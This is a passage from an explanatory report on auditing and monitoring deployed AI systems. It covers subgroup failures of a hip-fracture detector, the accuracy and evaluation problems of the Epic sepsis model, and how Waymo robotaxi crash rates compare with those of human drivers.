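As planned, the researchers compared results by sex, age and type of fracture. The network's AUC was at least 0.964 in every group, and the researchers saw no clear anomalies. A radiologist then looked at all ten of the network's errors and noticed that abnormal bones were overrepresented among them.

The team went back through the 400 images and found six hips with a badly deformed joint or with Paget's disease, which disrupts the normal structure of bone. The network had misread three of the six, missing two fractures and raising its only false alarm of the test. Its error rate was 50% on these hips and 2.5% overall.

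These six hips made up 1.5% of the images but accounted for 30% of the errors. But leaving them out would lower the overall error rate only from 2.5% to 1.8%, a change too small to raise suspicion.

Another missed fracture was one that a person would consider easy to spot, because the broken pieces had moved well apart. The AUC for moderately and severely displaced fractures was 1.000, so this one probably scored higher than nearly all the unbroken hips, but it still fell below 0.62. The AUC again did not reflect a mistake that would have mattered to the patient.

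Three errors in six cases give only a rough estimate of the error rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12% to 88%. If the true error rate on diseased bone were 2.5%, three or more errors would occur in only about one in 3,400 samples of six. But the radiologist picked out this group because it contained errors, and any ten errors are likely to have something in common, so that figure overstates the evidence. The finding is a good reason to collect more X-rays of diseased hips, which are the only way to confirm it.

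### The audit as a procedure

*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) turns this kind of search into a procedure for developers and hospitals. Most of the procedure requires only running new cases through the system and seeing the results, so a hospital can do that part without access to the network's weights.

Auditors begin by mapping the task, including what happens before and after the system gives its output. When the hip detector finds a fracture, the patient is supposed to be admitted under the orthopaedic team, with further scans if needed. The intended benefits are earlier surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. Auditors can then work out the consequences of a missed fracture or a false alarm.

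Auditors then list the ways the system could fail, using an engineering technique called failure mode and effects analysis. They score each possible failure for severity, frequency and how hard it is to detect before it does harm, then combine the scores into a "risk priority number". The hip audit used scales from 1 to 4. A severity of 4 meant the failure could injure or kill. A frequency of 4 meant it could happen several times a day, and a frequency of 1 meant at most once in six months. The audit left out the detection score because staff would struggle to notice most of the failures.

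If auditors multiply the scores, a rare failure that could kill gets 4 × 1 = 4, the same as a harmless one that happens every day. Liu and colleagues therefore warn against treating the number as a measure of safety, or setting a level below which a risk is acceptable. The number is meant to help auditors decide what to examine first.

Auditors first check how the detector performs on subgroups. Some, such as age groups, are already in the hospital's records, while others, such as types of fracture, need an expert to label the images. Auditors also examine every error by hand, as the radiologist did in Adelaide. Finally, they alter the inputs and check whether the output changes. Researchers who did this with a COVID-19 detector found that the position of a patient's shoulders, or the markers that label left and right on an X-ray, could mislead it. Tests like these can expose faults that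 ordinary test cases never trigger, such as the kind described in Shakhovska and colleagues' theorem.

The last step is to assign a remedy to each risk. Developers can retrain the network with more examples of the group it performs poorly on, move the threshold or narrow the intended use. Hospitals can have a doctor check certain results, send some patients for a different test or stop using the system. They can also agree in advance to withdraw it if its performance falls below a set minimum.

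The hip audit recommended further monitoring of the suspected fault on diseased bone and, if it proved real, possibly excluding deformed hips from the intended use. Exclusion would work only if staff could recognise such hips before the software read the X-ray. The excluded patients would also lose whatever benefit the software brings to other patients.

### How many cases a subgroup needs

Suppose a system is 99% accurate overall but only 60% accurate in a subgroup that makes up 1% of cases. In 10,000 cases it makes 100 errors, and 40 of them fall in the subgroup's 100 cases. The other 60 errors are spread over 9,900 cases, so its accuracy there is 99.4%. If the system were as accurate in the subgroup as it is elsewhere, its overall accuracy would rise by only 0.4 percentage points.

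An auditor who can identify the subgroup needs surprisingly few cases to notice the problem. If its error rate were really 1%, the chance of at least one error in five cases would be

1 − 0.99⁵ = 4.9%

With an accuracy of 60%, the chance is

1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%

So an auditor can test five subgroup cases and treat any error as a warning. This catches the fault 92% of the time and raises a false alarm less than 5% of the time. Because the subgroup is rare, the auditor needs about 900 randomly chosen cases to be 95% sure of including five from it.

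Measuring the subgroup's accuracy takes far more cases. To estimate it to within 10 percentage points, the auditor needs about 93 subgroup cases, or roughly 9,300 randomly chosen cases. Milder faults are also harder to detect. If the subgroup's accuracy were 95% instead of 60%, the auditor would need about 135 subgroup cases for a similar chance of noticing the fault. The hip study's six diseased hips were therefore enough to reveal a severe fault, but not to measure it or to rule out milder ones in other groups of that size.

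False alarms become more likely as auditors check more subgroups. With 20 independent subgroups and a 5% false-alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. The usual correction is to divide the 5% by 20, which means requiring stronger evidence from each subgroup. In the example above, the auditor would then need 12 subgroup cases instead of five to keep the 92% chance of catching the fault.

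Liu and colleagues prefer to accept the false alarms at first and then confirm each suspicion on a new, larger sample. This makes sense when a missed fault could injure someone and a false alarm only requires some extra labelling. An audit report that stops at the first stage therefore contains unconfirmed suspicions, some of them wrong.

### Groups that nobody thought of

These calculations assume that someone knows which cases belong to the subgroup, and often nobody does. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of FDA-authorised medical AI devices in which fewer than 19% reported results by age group and fewer than 4% gave information on race or ethnicity. Better records would help only partly because, as *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out, the failures that matter to doctors do not always follow the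 categories developers record.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) compared ways of finding such groups. In one, an expert lists the important subtypes in advance and labels them. This showed that the Adelaide hip detector had a sensitivity of 90% on subtle fractures, compared with 98% on all fractures. The method cannot reveal subtypes missing from the expert's list, which did not include Paget's disease.

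Another way to find failures is to look for patterns in the errors. A radiologist reviewing a detector of collapsed lungs saw that the cases it missed often had no chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition. The detector's AUC was 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without, so it was worst at finding untreated patients, who are in the most danger. The overall AUC was still 0.87 because 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain. But a reviewer can miss a pattern, especially one that involves only a few cases.

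The 2019 study also tested a simple program that clusters images by how the network represents them. On the lung X-rays, 17% of the images in the cluster with many errors showed drains, compared with 84% in the cluster with few errors, so the program had found the pattern without help. On X-rays of arms and hands, it did not separate the known subtypes usefully.

### Automated searches

Recent programs build on this idea. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), they traditionally count a group as failing if its average error exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen margin. The hard part is finding groups that meet this condition and also share something a doctor could recognise.

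*Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) used a general-purpose image model to describe each image, added the prediction of the classifier under test, and sorted the images into 15 groups. On chest X-rays, the classifier was about 90% accurate in most groups but less than 60% accurate in some. In a test on skin lesions, accuracy was 5% in one group of 738 images. Comparisons by recorded features such as age and sex had shown neither problem.

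Their 2026 study examined a network that detects enlarged hearts, using a collection of 223,228 chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 80% to 95% across groups defined by recorded features, and from 61% to 92% across the groups the program found. Many of the new groups made sense to the researchers, such as one of the worst-performing, which pacemakers helped define. Others remained unexplained, including two with similar recorded features on which the network's sensitivity differed by 24 percentage points.

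The comparison makes the program look somewhat better than it is, because the program uses the network's own predictions to form the groups. In the worst group, the network called nearly every heart enlarged, so its sensitivity was 98% and its specificity 2%. A program that groups the cases a network calls positive will get figures like these even when the patients have nothing else in common. Bissoto and colleagues do guard against chance findings by forming the groups on one set of images and measuring accuracy on another.

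Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, group X-rays by their balance of coarse and fine detail rather than by the network's internal representation of them. They argue that training teaches a network to ignore differences in image quality, so a search based on that representation may overlook the differences that cause errors. The AUC varied more between these groups than between random groups of the same sizes, in some cases nearly twice as much. Results were often much worse for images with an unusual balance, but sometimes better.

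Researchers can test whether such programs identify the right cases by planting a fault and checking whether the program finds it. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, trained classifiers with three known faults. When their program used images alone, between 57% and 67% of its ten highest-ranked cases belonged to the faulty group. Adding written reports or scan records often helped. With scan records alone, the figure reached 91% for a fault involving side-view X-rays, though the records state which view each X-ray shows. For a fault caused by wrong labels in the training data, using scan records alone found no valid group in more than half of the runs.

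The faulty group made up 20% of the cases in these tests, but the diseased hips in Adelaide made up only 1.5%, so an automated search might well have missed them. For example, Halimi and colleagues' method puts all clusters of fewer than ten images into a single group of outliers, which could have mixed the six diseased hips with unrelated images. The radiologist found them because someone trained to read X-rays recognises Paget's disease on sight.

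### What the heat maps added

The radiologist who examined the errors also had heat maps of the X-rays, which showed that the network tended to concentrate on the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck. This edge is part of Shenton's line, a curve that doctors check for breaks. The maps rarely highlighted the outer edge, even when it was plainly broken and the network had correctly found the fracture.

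This suggested why the network had missed the fracture with widely separated pieces. The outer edge was clearly broken, but the pieces had come to rest so that the inner curve looked intact, and the network may have classified the hip as healthy because of that curve. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues caution that one error proves little. Auditors could test the idea by collecting more displaced fractures, some with an apparently intact inner curve and some without, and comparing the miss rates.

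The heat maps therefore gave the auditors a hypothesis worth testing, but they did not reveal the two most serious problems. The auditors found the drop in sensitivity at Stanford by counting missed fractures, and the trouble with diseased bone by looking at which images the network got wrong. The maps could also have misled someone who saw them first, because a network that attends to Shenton's line appears to read X-rays as a radiologist would.

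Oakden-Rayner, who also co-wrote Ghassemi and colleagues' critique of explanations, sees explanations as tools for developers and auditors who study many cases, not for doctors deciding about one patient. In one successful use, heat maps showed that a skin-cancer detector was focusing on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious moles.

Auditors can learn more from a network designed to be explained. *CB-SLICE* (2026) uses networks that predict a set of named features and then base their answer on them. An auditor can test whether a feature caused an error by correcting that feature and seeing whether the answer changes. The hip detector was not built this way, and if it had been, its developers would have had to choose the features in advance, much as the expert in the 2019 study had to choose the subtypes.

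## The Epic sepsis model: wide use before outside testing

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues audited the hip-fracture detector before doctors used it on patients. By contrast, hundreds of US hospitals began using the Epic sepsis model before anyone outside Epic had published a test of its accuracy.

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can damage organs. It kills more than 350,000 people a year in the United States, according to STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn't predict victory*. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives, but the first signs, such as fever and a fast pulse, have many other causes.

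Epic Systems makes the electronic record software that many US hospitals use. In 2018 it released a model that uses data in a patient's record, including vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses and drugs, to calculate a sepsis risk score from 0 to 100. The score updates every 15 or 20 minutes during the patient's stay. The first version was a logistic regression, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a score. When the score reaches a threshold, the software alerts staff. Epic suggested a threshold between 5 and 8, and the University of Michigan's hospital chose 6.

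Epic had developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. Hospitals could adopt it easily because it worked inside software they already had. They also wanted it because clinical guidelines recommend screening patients for sepsis and a federal quality measure rewards early treatment. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* notes that no one has to file a central report when faulty AI of this kind affects a patient's care, so a hospital could not learn from failures elsewhere.

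### The first outside test

In June 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent evaluation of the model covering 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. They left out stays in which staff could have received an alert, so that the alerts could not influence the results. They counted a score of 6 or more as an alert.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
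|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 843 | 1,709 | 2,552 |
| No sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 | 35,903 |
| Total | 6,971 | 31,484 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 18% of all hospital stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. About one alert in eight was correct. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

Most of the correct alerts would have added little, because doctors were already treating the patient. Only 183 of the 843 were for patients who did not get antibiotics in time. Counting false alarms, staff would have had to respond to about 38 alerts to reach one of these patients.

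According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold and that the alerts might have helped those 183 patients. But a higher threshold would have raised the share of missed cases above 67%, and it would not have raised the AUC.

Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, thought the two sides disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic had identified cases by hospital billing codes. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that during development Epic had also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened. A model trained that way learns to predict what doctors already know they are about to do.

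IHPI's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of nine hospitals in which the model did worse at those where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common.

### When a prediction still counts

A score that rises after a doctor has ordered antibiotics comes too late to help with that decision. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined 77,582 stays at the same Michigan hospital to find out how much of the model's accuracy came from such scores. They calculated accuracy using each patient's highest score up to a cut-off point, then repeated the calculation with earlier cut-offs.

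Suppose a patient's first scores are 2, 3 and 4. A doctor orders antibiotics, and the next score is 13. The patient then meets the formal criteria for sepsis, and the score reaches 20. With a threshold of 6, the model counts as having caught the case if researchers include scores from the whole stay, or all scores from before the patient met the criteria. If they include only scores from before the doctor ordered antibiotics, the highest is 4 and the model has missed the case.

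| Scores counted | AUC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order suggesting that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a test for lactate, a chemical that builds up in the blood of very ill patients. In 85% of the stays with sepsis, a doctor had placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria. In the study, 4.9% of patients developed sepsis, so an alert that is right 5% of the time provides almost no information.

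Kamran and colleagues suspect that the model relied on signs that clinicians already suspected sepsis, partly because antibiotics were among its inputs. But they also built a simple model that used no clinicians' orders, and its AUC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51. Any model has less information early in a stay, so part of the drop comes from the task being harder.

The scoring method may also have contributed. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours, so they had few scores before treatment. Patients who never had sepsis, or any of these orders, could accumulate scores for days, which gave them more chances of a high one. This could push the AUC below 0.5 even if the model had a slight ability to predict sepsis.

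### More alerts during the pandemic

The first weeks of COVID-19 showed that monitoring a model in use is harder than testing it on old records. In April 2020 the Michigan hospital paused its sepsis alerts after nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined whether alerts had also increased at other hospitals. It compared the third week before each health system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%, and the number of alerts rose from 953 to 1,363 a day, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients.

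Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker. Even if none of the absent patients would have caused an alert, the drop in patient numbers would have raised the share of patients with alerts only from 9% to 14%. The rest of the increase came from additional alerts.

This was drift in the inputs, and anyone could see it by counting alerts, but the count could not show whether the new alerts were wrong. Many COVID-19 patients were dangerously ill, and Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy. They point out that even correct alerts might have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial infections. Michigan had to decide whether to pause the alerts before anyone could know how many patients a pause would harm.

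### Outcomes that depend on the definition

To measure the model's accuracy, a hospital has to decide which patients had sepsis. No single test can determine this, and three definitions are in common use. Sepsis-3 is an international consensus definition used mainly in research. US authorities use SEP-1 to judge hospitals' treatment and the Adult Sepsis Event to track the disease.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) tested the second version of Epic's model in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. They applied all three sepsis definitions to the same 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts.

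| Definition | Patients who met it | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 0.85 |

The model and its scores were the same in each row, so a hospital that changed its definition between two annual reviews could record an improvement or a decline that never happened.

The recorded time of onset can also be too late for judging an early warning. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read accounts of eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics seven hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. An alert two hours before the recorded onset would therefore count as early in an evaluation, but it would come five hours after these clinicians would, on average, have started treatment.

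Sepsis-3 can also miss cases, because researchers usually apply it by searching records for signs of organ failure near an order for a culture and at least two doses of antibiotics. Staff who don't recognise a patient's sepsis don't order these, so the search doesn't find the case. If the model had flagged that patient and staff had ignored the alert, the evaluation would count a correct alert as a false alarm.

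### Alerts that change the record

When staff respond to alerts, they also change the outcomes that the hospital later uses to judge the alerts. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 100 will develop sepsis if nobody intervenes. The model flags 150 patients, including 80 of those 100. If staff never see the alerts, the records will show that 53% of the alerts were correct and that the model found 80% of the cases.

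Now suppose that staff treat the flagged patients early and prevent half of those 80 cases. The records will show 60 cases of sepsis, 40 of them flagged. Only 40 of the 150 alerts will look correct, and the 40 patients who avoided sepsis through early treatment will be counted as false alarms. If staff prevented all 80 cases, all 150 alerts would look like false alarms.

The opposite error can occur when an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for a reason other than sepsis. The patient then meets the recorded definition of sepsis, and the alert looks correct. The table shows the effect if this happens to 20 of the 70 patients whom the model wrongly flagged.

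| Effect of the alerts | Recorded sepsis cases | Alerts that look correct | Share of cases that look flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because staff do not see them | 100 | 80 of 150 (53%) | 80% |
| Staff prevent 40 cases | 60 | 40 of 150 (27%) | 67% |
| Staff treat 20 other patients for sepsis | 120 | 100 of 150 (67%) | 83% |
| Both | 80 | 60 of 150 (40%) | 75% |

The model predicts equally well in every row. A manager who saw the figure fall from 53% to 40% might switch off alerts that were saving patients. Retraining the model on the new records would teach it that the warning signs were often harmless, much as the pneumonia model learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk.

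The size of these effects in real hospitals remains uncertain. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* pools 18 studies of various alert systems and links the systems to a 19% lower risk of death. If alerts caused even part of that reduction, they must also have changed the records.

### Measuring accuracy while the alerts are on

Hospitals can avoid the problem at first by running a model silently, storing its scores without showing them to clinicians. Mass General Brigham did this with the second version from March to August 2024. Dutta and colleagues calculated the AUC each week and found no drift. But silent running delays any benefit to patients, and it stops being possible once staff depend on the alerts.

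A hospital that already uses alerts could withhold a random sample of them and use those patients' outcomes to measure how often the model is right when nobody responds to it. With Michigan's figures, withholding one alert in ten would affect about 697 stays, 84 of them with sepsis, which would be enough to estimate the share of correct alerts to within about 2.5 percentage points. About 18 of the 84 would be patients who received antibiotics late and whom an alert might have helped. An ethics committee would have to weigh that possible harm against the harm of unknowingly continuing to send thousands of useless alerts.

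Researchers can also use random assignment to measure whether alerts help patients, which matters more than whether they are accurate. MetroHealth, in Cleveland, randomly assigned emergency patients either to care from staff who saw Epic's alerts or to the usual care. The first group received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital. The trial took place before Epic released the second version, so a model that did badly in Michigan seems to have helped patients in Cleveland. One possible reason is that the Cleveland alerts also went to pharmacists, who could speed up the antibiotics. Because the trial tested the software and the pharmacists' involvement together, a hospital that only switched on the software could not count on the same benefit.

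Comparing wards is easier to organise because everyone on a ward follows the same routine. But wards differ, and the model performs better on some than on others. At Mass General Brigham, the AUC for predicting sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care. A hospital can reduce the problem by choosing at random which wards start using the model first. With ten wards, though, chance differences between them may hide a real effect, and doctors who work on several wards carry habits from one to another.

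Comparing the periods before and after a hospital turns on the alerts takes the least effort, but the result is the easiest to misread. Dutta and colleagues cite a study by Cull and colleagues in which the odds of dying from sepsis fell by 44% after alerts began, but they caution that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to record milder cases. If 20 of 100 recorded patients die one year, and the next year the hospital also records 50 mild cases of whom one dies, the death rate falls from 20% to 14% even though no more lives were saved.

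### The revised model

Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in August 2022, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (2022). The new version combines many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Epic adopted the Sepsis-3 definition and recommended training the model on each hospital's own records. It also made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, according to company documents cited in STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*.

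*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) is the largest outside test so far, covering 227,091 encounters at four health systems, including Michigan. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the new version beat the old one at every site. When only scores from before clinicians seemed to suspect sepsis were counted, the AUC ranged from 0.80 to 0.90. Correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours ahead of the clinicians, depending on the site.

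False alarms remain common. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients developed sepsis. That threshold was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's setting could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with false alarms. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a June 2026 study of 31,951 stays, reported an AUC of 0.86 and about the same burden of false alarms, with six false alerts for every true one.

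The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. The model caught 60% of the remaining cases, or about 42% of the total.

All four sites were using the new version's alerts during the study, so staff responses could have altered the results in either direction. The researchers considered testing both versions silently, but the hospitals depended on the alerts. They find it somewhat reassuring that the recorded rate of sepsis did not change. This is weak evidence, because cases prevented and extra cases recorded could cancel out, and the hospitals had already been using the old version's alerts. The silent test at Mass General Brigham is better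 evidence, and its AUC of 0.89 falls within the same range. However, counting only scores from before the first lactate order lowered that AUC to 0.75.

Neither study measured whether the second version saves lives. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version and that more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### Monitoring programmes in hospitals

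Few hospitals check their AI systems as thoroughly as these four did. *From Algorithm to Bedside*, an August 2026 guide for clinicians, states that most clinical AI tools in use are never systematically re-evaluated. A review cited in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* found that only 9% of AI health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release.

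Cost is one reason. *Mayo AI chief* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the chief AI officer of the Mayo Clinic, which has far more money and staff than most hospitals, said maintaining clinical AI costs far more than expected. To limit the expense, the Paragon Health Institute has proposed checking each device often at first and less often if its results stay stable. That schedule would suit gradual drift but not a pandemic, which can change a hospital's patients within three weeks, even after years of stable results.

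Another approach is to look for doubtful outputs as they occur. In *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, Fang, Cheuy and colleagues (2026) describe a method for radiology that flags low-confidence results, and they suggest requiring vendors to provide monitoring. A doubtful sepsis score is harder to check than a doubtful scan, which a doctor can look at again immediately, because the patient may not yet show signs that would confirm or rule out sepsis.

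### Whether an explanation would have helped

The first version was opaque, as critics complained, because Epic kept the details from the public. It was a weighted sum, which people could otherwise have read. The second version uses many decision trees, so it is much harder to read, and it predicts sepsis better.

Publishing the first version's inputs and weights would probably have exposed some of its problems sooner. A doctor who saw antibiotic orders among the inputs could have asked whether the score rose only after someone had decided to treat the patient. A nurse who saw that a new antibiotic order had triggered an alert could have dismissed it in seconds.

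Someone had to compare the scores with what happened to patients, and when, to learn how often doctors acted first and that two-thirds of cases would go unflagged. The model's weights would not have revealed either fact. Such comparisons also showed that removing antibiotics from the model's inputs would not have been enough to fix it, since the simple model that ignored clinicians' orders did no better than chance before treatment.

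A small study would have been enough for that comparison. With an AUC of 0.63, a sample of 100 hospital stays with sepsis and 100 without gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.55 to 0.71, entirely below the lowest AUC Epic had reported. By the researchers' definition of sepsis, the Michigan hospital had 100 cases about every two weeks.

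## Waymo's robotaxis: restricted roads, crash rates and recalls

Car crashes are easier to recognise than cases of sepsis, which hospitals had to identify before they could evaluate the Epic sepsis model. Since 2021 the US government has required companies to report crashes involving driverless cars. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, also publishes how far its cars drive. Researchers can therefore compare the crash rates of its robotaxis and human drivers without knowing how the software, much of it learned from data, reaches its decisions.

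### Where the cars may drive

Waymo's cars are at Level 4 on the industry's scale of driving automation. A Level 4 car does all the driving, with nobody on board ready to take over, but only under stated conditions, such as certain places and weather. Robbins would have allowed such cars only on roads without cyclists, pedestrians or human drivers. Waymo instead started on ordinary streets in a few areas and gradually widened the limits.

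Waymo first opened its robotaxis to the public in Phoenix in 2020, then added San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and a small service in Austin in 2024. The driverless cars stayed off freeways until the end of 2024. According to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026), Waymo had 13 operating areas by November 2026 and had used freeways in five of them: the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin.

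In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must approve the areas and vehicles for each expansion, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) must approve the passenger service. In August, the commission accepted Waymo's safety plan for a larger part of the state and for a new vehicle, the Ojai, more than six months after the company applied (CPUC, 2026). Emergency services can also tell a company to get its cars out of an area within two minutes, under rules described in California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*.

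A Level 4 car that runs into trouble is supposed to stop safely by itself. It can also request information or advice from a human remote assistant. Waymo enforces some limits from outside the car, through the maps it loads and controls tied to the weather. Other limits depend on the car recognising where it is. The drone's monitor in the German flight tests compared altitude and speed with fixed numbers, but a robotaxi has to recognise a row of cones, a flooded lane or the stop sign that swings out from a school bus.

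### Comparing robotaxis with human drivers

Raw crash counts make robotaxis look more dangerous than they are. Before June 2025, companies had to report almost any contact, including a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Human drivers usually have to report a crash to the police only if it injures someone or does more than about $1,000 of damage, and even then they often don't. By one federal estimate, more than half of all crashes never reach the police.

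The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, dealt with this by reading the reports. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, started with 1,692 federal records from July 2021 to December 2024, which came to 977 incidents after they removed duplicates. They then excluded incidents that happened off public roads, had a person driving or were not really crashes, which left 736.

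For each of the 736 crashes, three researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name on its side. A crash that set off an airbag counted, but one after which someone complained of pain but left the scene usually did not. Two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the cases on which they differed. They counted every "maybe" as a yes, which raises the robotaxis' crash count. In total, 159 crashes qualified, and 64 of these involved Waymo cars with no human driver.

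Such judgements are subjective, but the researchers could check them against mentions of police involvement in the federal records. Those mentions appeared for 68% of the crashes coded as reportable, 42% of those coded as possibly reportable and 16% of the rest.

| Area | Driverless miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
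| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.555 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |
| All four | 50.0 million | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The driverless cars did not use freeways in those years, so Teoh and colleagues excluded freeway crashes and miles from the human figures to compare the same types of road. About 22% of human drivers' crashes happened on freeways.

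Based on 64 crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the overall difference runs from 60% to 75% fewer crashes. Waymo's cars were not the striking vehicle in 53 of the 64 crashes, and in two-vehicle crashes they rear-ended another car only twice.

The human and Waymo crash rates still come from only roughly similar roads. The human figure for San Francisco covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mostly in the city itself. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of people's, and nobody publishes the mileage by speed limit needed to correct for that. The human average also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues point out that a crash rate below that average does not by itself make a car safe.

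### Two crashes in Austin

Austin is the only city in the table where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers, but the difference means very little. Waymo had two crashes in 555,000 miles, and human drivers would average 1.9 over the same distance.

To find the 95% interval, we look for the lowest and highest averages that are reasonably compatible with a count of two. If the true average over that distance were 0.24 crashes, two or more would happen only 2.5% of the time. If it were 7.2, two or fewer would happen only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both by 0.555 gives

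0.24 / 0.555 ≈ 0.4 and 7.2 / 0.555 ≈ 13 crashes per million miles

Waymo's true crash rate in Austin could have been anywhere from about one-eighth of the human rate of 3.48 to nearly four times that rate. Even if the cars were as safe there as in the other cities, they would have had about a 16% chance of two or more crashes.

### Waymo's own figures

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, according to the safety page it updated that September. Waymo reports that, per mile, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than human drivers, 82% fewer in which an airbag went off, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The last figure reflects about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. In Austin, where its cars have now driven 21 million miles, the rate of injury crashes was 84% below the human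 rate.

Waymo uses a different method from IIHS. It counts only crashes that cause an injury or deploy an airbag. These are harder to overlook than dents, so no one has to judge which crashes a reasonable person would report. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes go unreported and raises the human injury crash rate to match. Without that correction, the 82% reduction in injury crashes relative to human drivers would be about 74%.

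Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, which greatly changes the comparison in San Francisco. The human rate there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with Teoh and colleagues' 1.27 for the whole urban area. The correction for unreported crashes explains only part of the gap, and most of the rest probably comes from comparing with different streets. Waymo's own rate, 0.67, is 90% below the first figure and about half the second. The size of the difference is therefore much less certain than the finding that Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers.

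Waymo's reporting on its own product deserves some suspicion, but outsiders can check the crash data because Waymo takes it from federal reports and publishes the report numbers. The mileage is harder to check, and IIHS also relied on Waymo for that figure.

The human benchmark leaves out freeways, as does the IIHS study, so neither comparison shows how the cars perform there. The 271 million miles were also driven with many versions of the software, so if an update makes the cars worse in one situation, years of good results will hide it for some time.

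### Deaths

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would need

3 / (1.09 per 100 million miles) ≈ 275 million miles

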